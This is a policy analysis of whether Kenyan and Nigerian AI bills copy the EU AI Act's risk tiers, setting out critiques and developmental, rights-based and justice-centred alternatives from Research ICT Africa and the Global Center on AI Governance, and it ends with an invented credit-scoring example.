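# Developmental and rights-based alternatives to copying the EU AI Act's risk tiers in Africa

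## The EU's risk tiers and the African bills that borrow them

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in June 2024, sorts uses of AI into levels of risk and imposes heavier duties at higher levels. Legislators in Kenya and Nigeria have drafted AI rules that also sort systems by risk. Researchers at Research ICT Africa and the Global Center on AI Governance argue that African states should instead base regulation on their own development needs, institutions and human rights commitments.

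RIA is a digital policy think tank in Cape Town. GCG is a research organisation founded in 2024 that runs the African Observatory on Responsible AI and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares how countries govern AI. Their researchers differ in how far they reject risk tiers, so it matters what the European scheme contains and how much of it appears in African bills.

### How the Act sorts a system

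The Act mostly classifies uses of AI rather than the technologies themselves. Face-matching software that unlocks a phone faces almost no new duties, but police who use similar software to scan a crowd may be breaking the law.

A company checking its own system starts with Article 5, which lists the prohibited practices. These include AI that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions, or exploits their age, disability or poverty to do so; social scoring; predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone; scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases; and reading emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except in a few cases, such as the search for a missing person. A 2026 amendment added AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which make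 fake nude images of real people.

A system that is not prohibited is high-risk under Article 6 if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already covers and that an outside body has to check before sale. Software that reads scans as part of a medical device is a typical case. A system is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections. The annex lists particular uses within each area, so essential services includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud.

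A provider, meaning whoever develops a system and markets it under their own name, can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk group by documenting why it poses no significant risk. For example, the system might only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person to assess. An Annex III system that profiles people always stays in the high-risk group.

Article 50 adds transparency duties. A chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, generated images and audio must carry a machine-readable mark, and anyone publishing a deepfake must disclose it. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems, although diagrams of the Act usually show the systems they cover as a separate tier below high-risk. The European Commission calls everything else, such as spam filters and most video games, minimal risk, and the Act provides little for these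 systems beyond voluntary codes of conduct.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because they can't be classified by a single use. Providers must document the model, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The provider of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents.

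### What a high-risk provider owes, and from when

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. They must manage risk throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, build in logging, give usable instructions to the organisations that deploy the system, design it so that people can oversee it, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before sale, they check the system against those requirements in a conformity assessment, affix the CE mark and enter most Annex III systems in an EU database. After sale, they monitor the system and report serious incidents. Deployers have fewer duties, though public bodies and some private deployers, such as lenders, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

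For most Annex III uses, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. Some biometric systems need assessment by an independent "notified body", and AI inside regulated products goes through whatever outside check the product already needed. Once a system is on the market, national authorities can demand documents, investigate and order it withdrawn. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Each member state has to set up its own enforcement, which takes time even in a rich country. The Oireachtas' *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) describes the Irish bill that would create an AI office, an adjudication system and criminal penalties. The bill's second-stage debate was scheduled for 24 June 2026, two years after the EU adopted the Act.

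Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. The cap is the higher of the two figures, except for small firms, for which it is the lower.

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The original prohibitions took effect in February 2025, the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025, and the nudification ban on 2 December 2026. Most of the rest, including the Annex III duties, was due in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A government that copies the high-risk rules today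 therefore does so before any European company has had to follow them.

### Transplants and the Brussels Effect

A legal transplant is a rule or legal scheme that one legal system takes from another. The term is neutral. Alan Watson, the legal historian who popularized it in the 1970s, thought borrowing was the usual way law develops.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond the EU the Brussels Effect. It can happen through markets, when a firm that sells in Europe builds to European rules and then finds it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere. It can also happen when governments write similar laws. An African firm with European customers faces the market effect whatever its own parliament decides. iAfrica (2026), covering a report by the Nairobi digital law organisation The Lawyers Hub and the French development agency AFD, put the initial cost of compliance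 at €193,000 to €330,000, rising above €400,000 with annual maintenance. The dispute over copying is about governments writing similar laws, which an African legislature can choose to do or not.

### What the Kenyan and Nigerian bills take

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu, is the clearest case of an African bill borrowing the EU's risk tiers. The Standard's *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* lists alignment with the EU Act among the bill's aims, and the Lawyers Hub report described its risk classes as modelled on the EU approach. Nigeria's AI provisions are part of the much broader National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill.

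The table's Kenyan column follows the Senate's summary, Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), and the clause-by-clause text in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a commentary by the law firm Oraro. The Nigerian column is less certain because it relies on press accounts, mainly WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026) and Tech In Africa's *AI Regulation in Africa 2026*.

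| | EU Act | Kenyan bill | Nigerian bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Prohibited, high-risk, transparency-only, minimal | Unacceptable, high, limited, minimal | Several, by risk; finance, public administration and surveillance rank high |
| Who decides what goes in them | The legislature, in lists within the Act | A new AI Commissioner and the ICT minister, by regulation | NITDA, the national IT agency |
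| Main high-risk duties | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, conformity assessment | Risk and human rights assessments, five years of records, annual reports | Licence, annual impact assessment |
| Enforcement | National authorities; AI Office for general-purpose models | Office of the AI Commissioner | NITDA |
| Top penalty | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | KSh 5 million (about $38,500), two years in prison, or both | ₦10 million (about $7,000) or 2% of revenue in Nigeria |
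| Status in early December 2026 | In force, high-risk duties postponed | Committee advises the Senate to drop it | At third reading in July; no assent reported |

Kenya's bill uses the same four class names as the usual EU diagram, but the classes cover different systems. Clause 25 bans unacceptable-risk systems but describes them only as posing "severe threats", without a list like the one in Article 5 of the EU Act. It describes high risk by whole sectors, including healthcare, education, finance and agriculture, the last of which is not an Annex III area. Under a literal reading, an app that helps farmers recognise a crop disease would be high-risk in Kenya but minimal-risk in the EU. Another clause narrows the high-risk group to systems posing "significant risks" and leaves the detail to regulations, so the boundary would be unclear until the minister set it. Oraro asked for a definition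 of each tier, arguing that vague categories could confuse industry.

The tiers also have less effect on legal duties in the Kenyan bill. Every provider or deployer, whatever the system's class, would have to disclose its purpose and limits, how automated it is and what they have done about bias. Failure to disclose would be an offence carrying up to six months in prison. Even the maker of a spam filter would have a legal duty, whereas the EU imposes almost none. The drafters took the EU's labels but loosened the link between a system's class and its duties, which is the basis of risk-based regulation.

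Other parts of the bill borrow little from the EU AI Act. Anyone whose system is likely to affect employment would have to assess the job losses and help with retraining. Test schemes for new products, known as regulatory sandboxes, would favour innovations that meet national priorities, and the Commissioner would promote access to AI in underserved areas. One of the budget clauses refers to "the Data Commissioner", which suggests that the drafters copied the clause from Kenya's own Data Protection Act.

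The prison terms are a Kenyan choice too. The EU Act sets fines and leaves any criminal penalties to member states. Oraro judged the Kenyan punishments reasonable and proportionate, but the Senate's ICT committee disagreed. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the committee rejected the bill in October because the penalties were too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young sector. The article also describes an AI Authority and turnover-based fines, but neither appears in the Senate's digest or in Oraro's text of the bill. In the most recent report, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (4 December), Whitehead (2026) says the committee has recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and wants a national policy before any AI law. The recommendation is not a Senate vote,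 but the bill's prospects look poor.

The evidence of copying is thinner in Nigeria, whose bill resembles the EU Act but may not be derived from it. The National Assembly's draft is chiefly a law on electronic transactions and digital public services. Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's ICT committee, listed a framework for AI last among its aims at a Lagos conference. ThisDay's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (July 2026) quotes him as saying that the framework sorts AI systems into "about four or five" categories, with different requirements for each. Tech In Africa presents this classification as in line with the EU Act, but it also reports that high-risk systems would need a licence from the regulator, which the EU Act does not generally require. The idea of sorting by risk could also have come from elsewhere, since the OECD has worked on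 classifying AI risks too.

Salisu expected the bill to become law within weeks, and WeeTracker had earlier reported an expected date of March 2026. No reports of presidential assent seem to have followed. It is also unsettled who would regulate AI in the long run, because a separate 2025 bill would set up a National AI Commission, according to IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*.

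5A Law Firm's *AI, Personal Data Protection, And Corporate Liability In Ethiopia* (2026) describes Ethiopia's first comprehensive data protection law and a national AI policy that the federal executive has approved. Neither is an AI statute with risk tiers, and no draft of one appears to be public. A claim that Ethiopia has copied the EU's tiers would have to rest on the text of the policy.

### How widespread is the copying?

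Few countries outside Africa have copied the Act. Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, both stalled in the legislature, and Peru with two laws that echo the European model. Norway is adopting the Act itself, as it routinely does with EU market law. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland have all chosen lighter approaches. South Korea's AI Basic Act uses similar language about risk and transparency but omits the heavy inspection before launch and caps fines at about €21,000.

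Bologa attributes this to the Act's complexity, its arrival before international bodies had settled on an approach, and the costs it imposes on firms before they have launched anything. The last reason fits the Nairobi case, where the committee feared that compliance costs would drive out local developers. But the essay is about whether major economies follow Brussels and covers no African countries, so it cannot show that African governments are not copying the Act. It does undercut any suggestion that they would be joining a worldwide movement if they did.

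Mwanaspoti's *Kenya plans powerful watchdog to police AI systems use* reported that none of Africa's 55 countries had a dedicated law regulating AI systems, though 16 had national strategies. *Ambition Without Architecture*, an opinion article in allAfrica, said in June 2026 that Nigeria had no such law. Tech In Africa says African states have moved to enforceable AI laws, but its leading example is the Nigerian bill, which it elsewhere calls upcoming, and much of the enforcement it describes is under data protection law.

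One prominent Kenyan bill adopts the EU's four risk classes but changes much of what they do. A Nigerian bill may also borrow from the EU, but the link is hard to establish. The African Union and South Africa have so far produced strategy and policy documents, not AI statutes. It is therefore too strong to say that African states are copying the EU's tiers into enacted law. For now, the case against copying mostly concerns drafts, which governments can still change.

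## The case against transplanting the tiers

Critics of copying the EU's tiers mainly argue that African regulators and citizens lack the information needed to sort AI systems by risk, and that earlier laws borrowed from Europe went largely unenforced. They also argue that compliance would cost local firms too much and that a European list of risky uses leaves out harms that matter in Africa. These arguments come from different critics, some of whom want risk tiers of some kind. Parts of the case would apply equally to any ambitious AI law.

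### Who knows enough to classify a system

In Daily Maverick's *Why South Africa needs a more holistic and contextual approach to AI*, Hanani Hlomani, a research fellow at RIA writing in a personal capacity, compared the EU AI Act, then still a draft, with a lighter British plan. He argued that both assume everyone involved has the same information and can assess AI risks accurately, which he called "far from the truth" in South Africa.

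He gives no data on who lacks what information, but Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues (2024) describe a similar gap in *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*. They point out that technology companies know far more than local regulators do, and that the opacity of AI systems makes this worse.

Whether a regulator's lack of information undermines the tiers depends on who classifies the systems. The EU legislature did most of this in advance. Credit-scoring software is high-risk because Annex III lists it, so neither the borrower nor the regulator has to estimate how likely it is to cause harm. The lack of information matters more afterwards. A provider can remove its own system from the high-risk group by documenting why it doesn't belong there, and for most listed uses it also checks its own compliance, so an authority with few engineers would often have to take the company's word.

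Kenya's risk classes are loosely described, so officials would need more knowledge at the outset to work out the details. A regulator that lacks information might do better with a closer copy of the EU Act, or at least a definite list of its own.

While preparing the Act, the Commission acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and the Parliament and member states later proposed additions to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, with little explanation. A legislature that copies Annex III is therefore copying a political compromise, and has no particular reason to think the same uses would pose the greatest risks in Africa.

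Hlomani also objected that tools such as ChatGPT have no fixed use to classify. The EU has since written separate rules for general-purpose models, which partly answers this objection. His own plan for South Africa starts with a national strategy and an advisory council drawn from government, business, civil society and academia. A framework law would follow, under which a minister or regulator could write new rules quickly. Ideally, he says, that law would be both prescriptive and risk-based, with independent monitoring. So he wants some sorting by risk, once the strategy and council are in place.

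A rights-based law would face the same shortage of information. People who are refused a loan can't contest an algorithm's part in the decision unless they know the bank used one.

### Borrowed laws and weak enforcement

Kinfe Yilma of the University of Leeds and Grace Mutung'u of Strathmore University in Nairobi, who belong to neither RIA nor GCG, base their case on what happened to data protection. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), they say that Africa's first data protection and cybercrime laws drew directly on European instruments. Many governments then failed to set up an oversight body, or set one up without the money to enforce the law. They fear that AI statutes would end up the same way. They suggest that the borrowing itself "perhaps" explains the weak enforcement, since the drafters rarely considered local conditions.

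*Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) names Ethiopia alongside Kenya as a country whose AI bill follows the EU's approach. It cites the Ethiopian bill article by article. The bill prohibits certain systems, sets criminal penalties and defines the regulatory powers of the Ethiopian AI Institute. This detail makes Ethiopia a better example of borrowing than its data protection law and AI policy would suggest.

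The choice of regulator is at least as worrying as the tiers. The Ethiopian AI Institute already has a mandate to develop and market AI products, so as regulator it would supervise its own competitors. A home-grown law that gave the institute this role would create the same conflict of interest.

The available figures on data protection only partly support Yilma and Mutung'u. Brookings (2024) counted about 36 of 54 African countries with formal data protection rules. According to iAfrica's description of the Lawyers Hub report, the number in 2026 is around 45, and 39 of those countries have an operational authority. In 2015 there were fewer than ten authorities. The two counts of countries with rules may use different definitions, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of growth. By the later count, only about six countries have a law but no working authority.

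Operational status is weak evidence of enforcement. An authority can have an office and a commissioner but no money for investigations, and none of these counts covers budgets, staff, decisions or fines. Yilma and Mutung'u could therefore be right about resources even if missing authorities are now rare.

It is harder to show that borrowing caused the weakness. If the cause is lack of money, a law designed in Nairobi or Addis Ababa would have the same problem. Testing the claim would mean comparing how well the same governments enforce borrowed and home-grown laws, which the article doesn't attempt. The rise from fewer than ten authorities to 39 in about a decade gives some support to the opposite view, that a country can borrow a law first and build its institutions afterward. Brookings takes roughly this view, treating data protection rules, and the digital ministries that nearly every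 African country now has, as a base for later AI legislation.

Plantinga and colleagues also warn against "exceptionalism", the belief that AI is so unlike other technology that it needs its own institutions. They argue that this belief can lead governments to overlook rules and agencies they already have. They searched the published laws and policies of twelve African countries for such rules and found quite a few. Zambia's data protection law restricts decisions made solely by automated processing and lets people ask for a human to intervene. South Africa's code on air-pollution modelling specifies which models are acceptable and requires enough disclosure for officials to judge the results. Many African banks already have teams that manage the risks of their financial models.

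This review covers what governments had published but not how well they carried it out. It shows that there are existing rules to build on, but it can't show that the agencies responsible for them could handle AI.

Kenya's bill illustrates the worry because it would create an AI Commissioner when the country already has a Data Commissioner. According to iAfrica, the Lawyers Hub report says the bill's credibility depends on funding the new office from the first day. Nigeria's bill would instead give the work to an existing agency, NITDA, so a government can evidently have risk classes without creating a new regulator.

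Weak institutions are a reason for caution about any law that needs an active regulator. That includes a rights-based law, because a right to challenge a decision has little effect without a court or commission that can hear the case. Yilma and Mutung'u still say there is "no doubt" that the continent needs AI laws.

### Where the €330,000 figure comes from

The Lawyers Hub report gives compliance costs of €193,000 to €330,000 for African firms, but these are European estimates from before the Act existed. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) calculated them for the European Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which assessed the Commission's original proposal. The Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out the study.

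*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), from the think tank CEPS, explains that the range covers setting up an entirely new quality management system, the documented procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the rules. Maintaining the system would cost another €71,400 a year. Only providers of high-risk AI need one, and only those without an existing system would pay the full amount.

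Even in Europe, the range isn't the whole cost of compliance. Renda and colleagues estimated that meeting the substantive requirements, such as those on training data, documentation and human oversight, would add about 17% to the cost of investing in an AI system, and conformity assessment another 13.5%. CEPS stressed that the 17% applies to a company that meets none of the substantive requirements as part of its normal business.

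The higher figure of "above €400,000" has a weaker basis. In 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, warned that a small or medium-sized business with a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS replied that he had probably added €330,000 to €71,400, which combines a one-off cost with a yearly one. The Lawyers Hub figure looks like the same sum, though Lawyers Hub does say that it includes annual maintenance.

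Mueller had some grounds for his reading. In the passage Tech Monitor reported him quoting from the study, the €193,000 to €330,050 covers both the management system and the conformity assessment of one product, but the study's conclusion and CEPS's later explanation assign it to the management system alone. The Tech Monitor article also carries a rebuttal that the estimate came from the medical devices sector and that a company starting from scratch would be a "truly exceptional case". Commission staff made a similar point in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), saying that most companies making AI systems already had quality management in place. That is much less likely to be true of a five-person start-up in Nairobi or Berlin than of a firm that makes medical scanners.

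Later industry estimates are higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that puts operating costs at €300,000 a year. The association represents companies that would have to pay these costs, which is a reason to treat the figure with some caution.

Whether the European range fits an African firm depends on where the firm sells. It is a reasonable first guess for a Kenyan company that offers recruitment software in Germany and has no quality management system.

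A company that sells only in Kenya has no obligations under the EU AI Act, and the Kenyan bill would require different tasks from those the study costed. The study also calculated its costs from the staff time each task would take. Salaries are usually lower in Nairobi than in Brussels, but specialist auditors may be scarcer, and the same expense would take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. There seems to be no published estimate for such a firm, so it is a mistake to quote the European range as the cost of an African law.

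The cost argument depends on how heavy the duties are and how many firms they reach. Tiers can limit the number of firms, since they are meant to confine the expensive duties to a minority of systems. CEPS assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. Kenya's bill would probably reach a larger share because it imposes a disclosure duty on everyone and has a sector-wide high-risk class, so a small Kenyan developer might well prefer the European arrangement.

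### Harms that a list of uses can miss

The most direct argument against the tiers concerns what they leave out. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, August 2025), a white paper by researchers at GCG, RIA and other institutions, describes the dangers of AI as seen from Africa and groups them by origin: malicious use, malfunction, and wider effects on society. The table compares some of its examples with the EU's classes.

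| Harm | Example in Segun and colleagues | Treatment under the EU Act |
|---|---|---|
| Police surveillance | Facial recognition cameras in Uganda | Live use mostly prohibited; other remote identification high-risk |
| Unfair credit scoring | Scores that ignore income from informal work | High-risk |
| Election manipulation | Accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments about Ghana's presidential election | High-risk only if the system is meant to influence votes |
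| Abuse of women | Deepfakes of women in politics and journalism | Disclosure duty; "nudification" apps now banned |
| Poor moderation in local languages | Hate speech that Meta's systems missed during Ethiopia's Tigray war | No high-risk class |
| Job losses | A chatbot at the telecoms company MTN that handles customer queries | Users must know it is a chatbot |
| Foreign dependence | Africa's share of the world's supercomputers, under 1% | None |
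| Electronic waste | About 15,000 tons sent to a dump in Accra | None |

The EU's classes deal reasonably well with the first two rows, where an identifiable organisation uses a system to make decisions about people. They do worse when someone misuses a general tool, as in the Ghanaian case. The last three harms hardly fit. A customer-service chatbot may be harmless in each conversation and still contribute to the loss of thousands of call-centre jobs, which an assessment of the chatbot alone would not detect. Annex III's employment entries cover hiring and managing workers, not replacing them.

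The AI Act relies on separate European laws on online platforms, data protection, discrimination, product safety and electronic waste. A country that copied only the tiers would not get the laws that cover what the Act leaves out. By Segun and colleagues' count, only 11 African countries have a national law, policy or regulation on electronic waste.

Some of the white paper's evidence is weak. For example, it says that AI-altered audio spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, but it cites a BBC article whose headline is about misinformation on academic qualifications. It acknowledges that its best-known figures on biased facial recognition come from systems built outside Africa. The general point about structural harms doesn't depend on these cases.

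The paper's action plan has five parts:

- a human rights-based approach to AI safety, with legal safeguards and a say for affected communities;
- an African AI Safety Institute to test models and study risks;
- public education about AI;
- an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages;
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security.

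None of these rules out risk tiers. A safety institute could even provide the evidence for drawing them. That evidence is scarce. GCG's Global Index on Responsible AI found activity on safety, accuracy and reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed. But the plan does very little about lost jobs or electronic waste, which would need labour, industrial and environmental policy. A rights-based AI law could overlook these problems almost as easily as a tiered one.

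### What can be said for sorting by risk

Risk-based regulation has a good general defence. It makes a government say what it is most worried about, spares low-risk products needless paperwork, and lets a regulator with little money spend it where the danger is greatest, which ought to matter more in a poor country than in a rich one. On this view, many of the EU Act's faults come from departing from risk-based regulation. The Act takes little account of a system's benefits, and it classifies whole categories of use as high-risk before anyone has looked at the particular product.

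An African legislature could repair those faults by redrawing the classes before adopting them. It could add content moderation in local languages, drop uses that hardly occur in the country, and reduce the requirements on small firms. Kenya's inclusion of agriculture shows that drafters are willing to change the list, even if the result there is too broad. Redrawing would address much of the complaint about missing uses, but it wouldn't help with dependence on foreign computing power, which isn't a use of AI.

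A more basic problem is that the Act protects rights with methods adapted from product safety law. Those methods assess degrees of risk across a population, but a rights violation is unlawful even if it happens to one person and the average outcome is good. The EU took this approach because it has no general power to legislate on human rights and passed the Act mainly under its power to regulate the internal market. The Act does give people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but most of its duties concern the product. Kenya's parliament isn't bound by the EU's constitutional limits and could write enforceable rights directly into an AI law. This objection applies to the tiers in particular, and from the evidence I think it is stronger than the objection about cost.

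Copying the AI Act would do little to improve access to the European market. If the two laws matched closely, exporters could save some work by preparing one set of documents for both markets, but they would still have to pass the EU's own checks. Under EU data protection law, the Commission can declare another country's rules adequate and let personal data flow there freely, but the AI Act has no equivalent. Kenya's bill also differs so much from the Act that complying with it would be little evidence of complying with the Act. Companies that sell only at home would gain nothing from easier access to Europe.

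Yilma and Mutung'u say the EU's approach is not "inherently problematic", but they object that African governments haven't worked out their own, starting from who controls the data, who benefits when the state uses AI, and who suffers when it goes wrong. Until governments do that, Yilma and Mutung'u want them to consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive areas such as healthcare. Someone would still have to decide which systems are high-risk. Ethiopia and Rwanda have used AI in screening for tuberculosis and cervical cancer, and a moratorium that is too broad could take those tools away from patients who have few other ways to get a diagnosis.

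## What developmental and rights-based regulation would do instead

Critics of the EU's risk tiers describe their alternative as developmental, just or rights-based, often in the same sentence. The three ideas overlap, but a government could pursue one and neglect the others.

Rights-based regulation starts from what people are entitled to, such as equal treatment or a fair hearing, and gives them ways to enforce it, however risky the system is. Developmental regulation aims to widen access to AI, build up local skills and firms, and spread the benefits. Justice-centred regulation, which Research ICT Africa (RIA) prefers, is mainly about power. RIA's *Beyond fairness* focuses on who builds AI systems, who controls the data and infrastructure behind them, who profits and who is shut out.

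*Governance beyond ethics* (Research ICT Africa, 2026) describes farm-advice systems that draw on knowledge Cameroonian farmers built up over centuries. The advice may aid development by improving harvests, and it may break no law. But the farmers almost certainly received neither credit nor adequate payment, so Research ICT Africa would still call the arrangement unjust.

### Risk and rights in Europe's own laws

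The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people rights over their personal data even when the processing is low-risk. They can ask to see the data, have it corrected and in many cases object to its use. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a company's duties depend mostly on the risk class of its system. Leufer and Hidvegi (2024), in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, argue that this move away from the GDPR's approach makes the Act less able to protect human rights. Both worked for the digital rights group Access Now, and they expected the risk-based model to spread through the Brussels Effect.

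The two laws are less different than that contrast suggests. The AI Act requires deployers such as public bodies and lenders to write a fundamental rights impact assessment that sets out who could be affected, what harm could follow, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. The weakness is that deployers assess themselves and don't have to consult the people affected.

The GDPR is also partly risk-based, since it requires an impact assessment only for high-risk processing. *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) argues that rights in both the GDPR and the AI Act work in practice as tools for managing risk and balancing interests. An African parliament could therefore pass a law full of rights that mostly produces paperwork for companies. Whether someone harmed by a system can do anything about it matters more than how many rights the law lists.

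The obvious regional source for such rights is the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which every African Union member except Morocco has ratified. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the Charter, resolved to study AI and robotics. The Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA, 2025) summarises the resulting study as a call for African-led policies anchored in the Charter, with fairness audits, transparency requirements and ways to obtain redress. Unlike the study, the Charter binds governments. Its Article 22 also recognises a right to development, which gives rights-based and developmental regulation in Africa a shared legal basis that the EU's treaties don't offer.

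### RIA's nine inquiries

RIA's *Just AI Framework of Inquiry* (Chetty and Sey, late 2025) is written for policymakers, technologists and researchers. It divides the subject into nine connected inquiries, including structural inequality, data justice, democratic governance and environmental sustainability. Researchers have also used the framework to examine human rights, economic justice and relational ethics, which judges a system partly by its effects on communities and relationships.

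RIA's criticism extends beyond the EU. According to Gentech News' *Research ICT Africa Develops Just AI Framework for Africa*, RIA considers today's dominant approaches inadequate because they are largely self-regulatory and designed for high-income countries. The second criticism may apply to the EU Act, but the first hardly does, since the Act is binding and carries heavy fines. Chetty and Sey oppose replicating models from richer economies, but their position doesn't rule out risk tiers. *Beyond fairness* doesn't rule them out either. It says Africa should adapt and question such models, and rework them entirely where necessary.

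In *Decoding Zambia's National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*, Nyakundi and Chetty (2025) applied four of the framework's inquiries to Zambia's strategy. They found that its plan for a National AI Council and sector working groups gave the country a reasonable basis for accountability. But marginalised groups had no meaningful part in writing the strategy, and its environmental goals needed a clearer connection to job losses and to sharing the gains from farming and mining. Checking individual products against the EU's tiers would probably not reveal either problem. However, a Zambian official couldn't use this kind of analysis to decide whether to let a particular product onto the market.

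Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI*, written after the institute's 2026 conference, makes proposals that are closer to law. When algorithms allocate welfare, direct policing or control access to credit, the institute wants governments to classify their use as "administrative action". The decisions would then have to be lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair, standards courts already apply to officials. The institute also proposes compulsory impact assessments that draw on local knowledge, and citizen-led oversight councils that could suspend harmful systems or order a redesign. On the developmental side, it wants regional computing hubs and communal data trusts so that African developers depend less on foreign cloud companies.

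### The August 2026 briefs

On 3 August 2026 Research ICT Africa published two policy briefs that apply the framework to surveillance and to procurement.

CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* reports that at least 11 African governments have spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance infrastructure that uses AI. *Governing AI-enabled surveillance in Africa* (Dube, 2026) finds weaknesses in oversight by courts, parliaments, data protection authorities, independent technical auditors, civil society and regional bodies, and in redress for people who have been harmed. People who believe the police have misused such a system have no independent body with clear authority to hear their complaints.

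Dube recommends permanent oversight institutions grounded in African human rights law, and wants affected communities to have a say in how surveillance systems are designed. The EU Act's restrictions on police facial recognition would still be useful, but they depend on someone being able to find out what the police are doing and stop them, and Dube gives evidence that often nobody can.

The developmental idea is most concrete in procurement. Dube (2026), in *Procurement as a justice failure*, argues that governments and large companies write tenders that small African firms can't win, because they bundle many services into one contract and ask for scale, a long track record and elaborate due diligence. When foreign vendors keep winning, governments lose influence over how the systems work. The paper's recommendations to regulators, African Union bodies and development partners aim to change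 who benefits from AI contracts, who carries the risk, whose knowledge counts, and who ends up with the value and control.

This conflicts with RIA's other proposals. A compulsory community impact assessment is also a form of due diligence, which a multinational can afford more easily than a start-up in Kampala can. RIA would have to scale the requirement to the firm's size or have the purchasing government pay for the assessment.

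### GCG's route through existing law

Rachel Adams of GCG starts from the laws a country already has. In Global Center on AI Governance's *What is AI Governance?*, which dates from about mid-2024, she sets out a cycle of five steps:

1. Adopt a policy that commits the government to act.
2. Review existing laws and amend them where AI affects them.
3. Identify the serious gaps that amendment can't fill.
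4. Introduce practical tools, such as reporting mechanisms and UNESCO's ethical impact assessment.
5. Keep reviewing what works.

She suggests modest amendments, such as adding clauses on automated decisions to a data protection law and extending whistleblower protection to contract workers on digital platforms. New AI legislation would come only where such amendments fall short.

Adams writes that regulation may be necessary in high-risk areas such as healthcare, and that people building socially useful AI told her they wanted government guidance or approval to give them certainty. But she worries that compliance costs will keep small firms out. A country that followed her cycle could end up with a short list of high-risk uses, after checking which ones its medical, banking and data laws already cover.

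The danger is that governments stop after the first step. Yilma and Wodajo observe that only a few African states have turned their AI strategies into legislation or other concrete measures. Adams sets no deadlines, so a minister could spend years on a policy and still be following the cycle.

GCG's African Observatory on Responsible AI took a similar position in its 2026 submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It asked the UN to collect good practices and flexible policy frameworks instead of pursuing detailed, prescriptive rules. It also asked for red lines based on human rights, ideally in a global convention, and for minimum standards enforceable worldwide. The submission also requested a global system of redress, a fund for computing power in the Global South, and procedures for withdrawing tools that fail to deliver "rights-based outputs".

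Flexible frameworks and enforceable minimum standards can coexist if the minimum is short and clear. But the observatory doesn't specify which practices the red lines would forbid, and that is the hardest part to agree on. Copying Article 5 of the EU Act, which lists prohibited practices, would at least give negotiators a text to debate.

### An invented example: a loan for a street trader

Suppose a lender in Durban buys a credit-scoring model from a foreign company, which trained it mainly on salaried people with bank accounts. Of 10,000 applicants, 9,000 have salaries and 1,000 are informal traders who deal in cash. The model misjudges 5% of the salaried applicants and 35% of the traders, mostly by rejecting traders who would have repaid. That makes 450 mistakes among salaried applicants and 350 among traders, so the overall error rate is 8%, which looks acceptable.

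This invented case illustrates a real problem. Research ICT Africa's 2026 conference report, *What does Just AI look like in practice?*, notes that credit-scoring systems learn from loan records shaped by decades of exclusion, particularly of rural women.

If South Africa had copied the EU Act, the model would be classed as high-risk. The foreign company would have to train it on data suited to the people and place it was meant for, document its tests and certify its own compliance. The lender would have to assess the effect on fundamental rights and tell applicants that it uses the system. A trader who was turned down could ask what part the score played in the decision. A conscientious provider would break down the errors by type of income and find the problem before selling the model.

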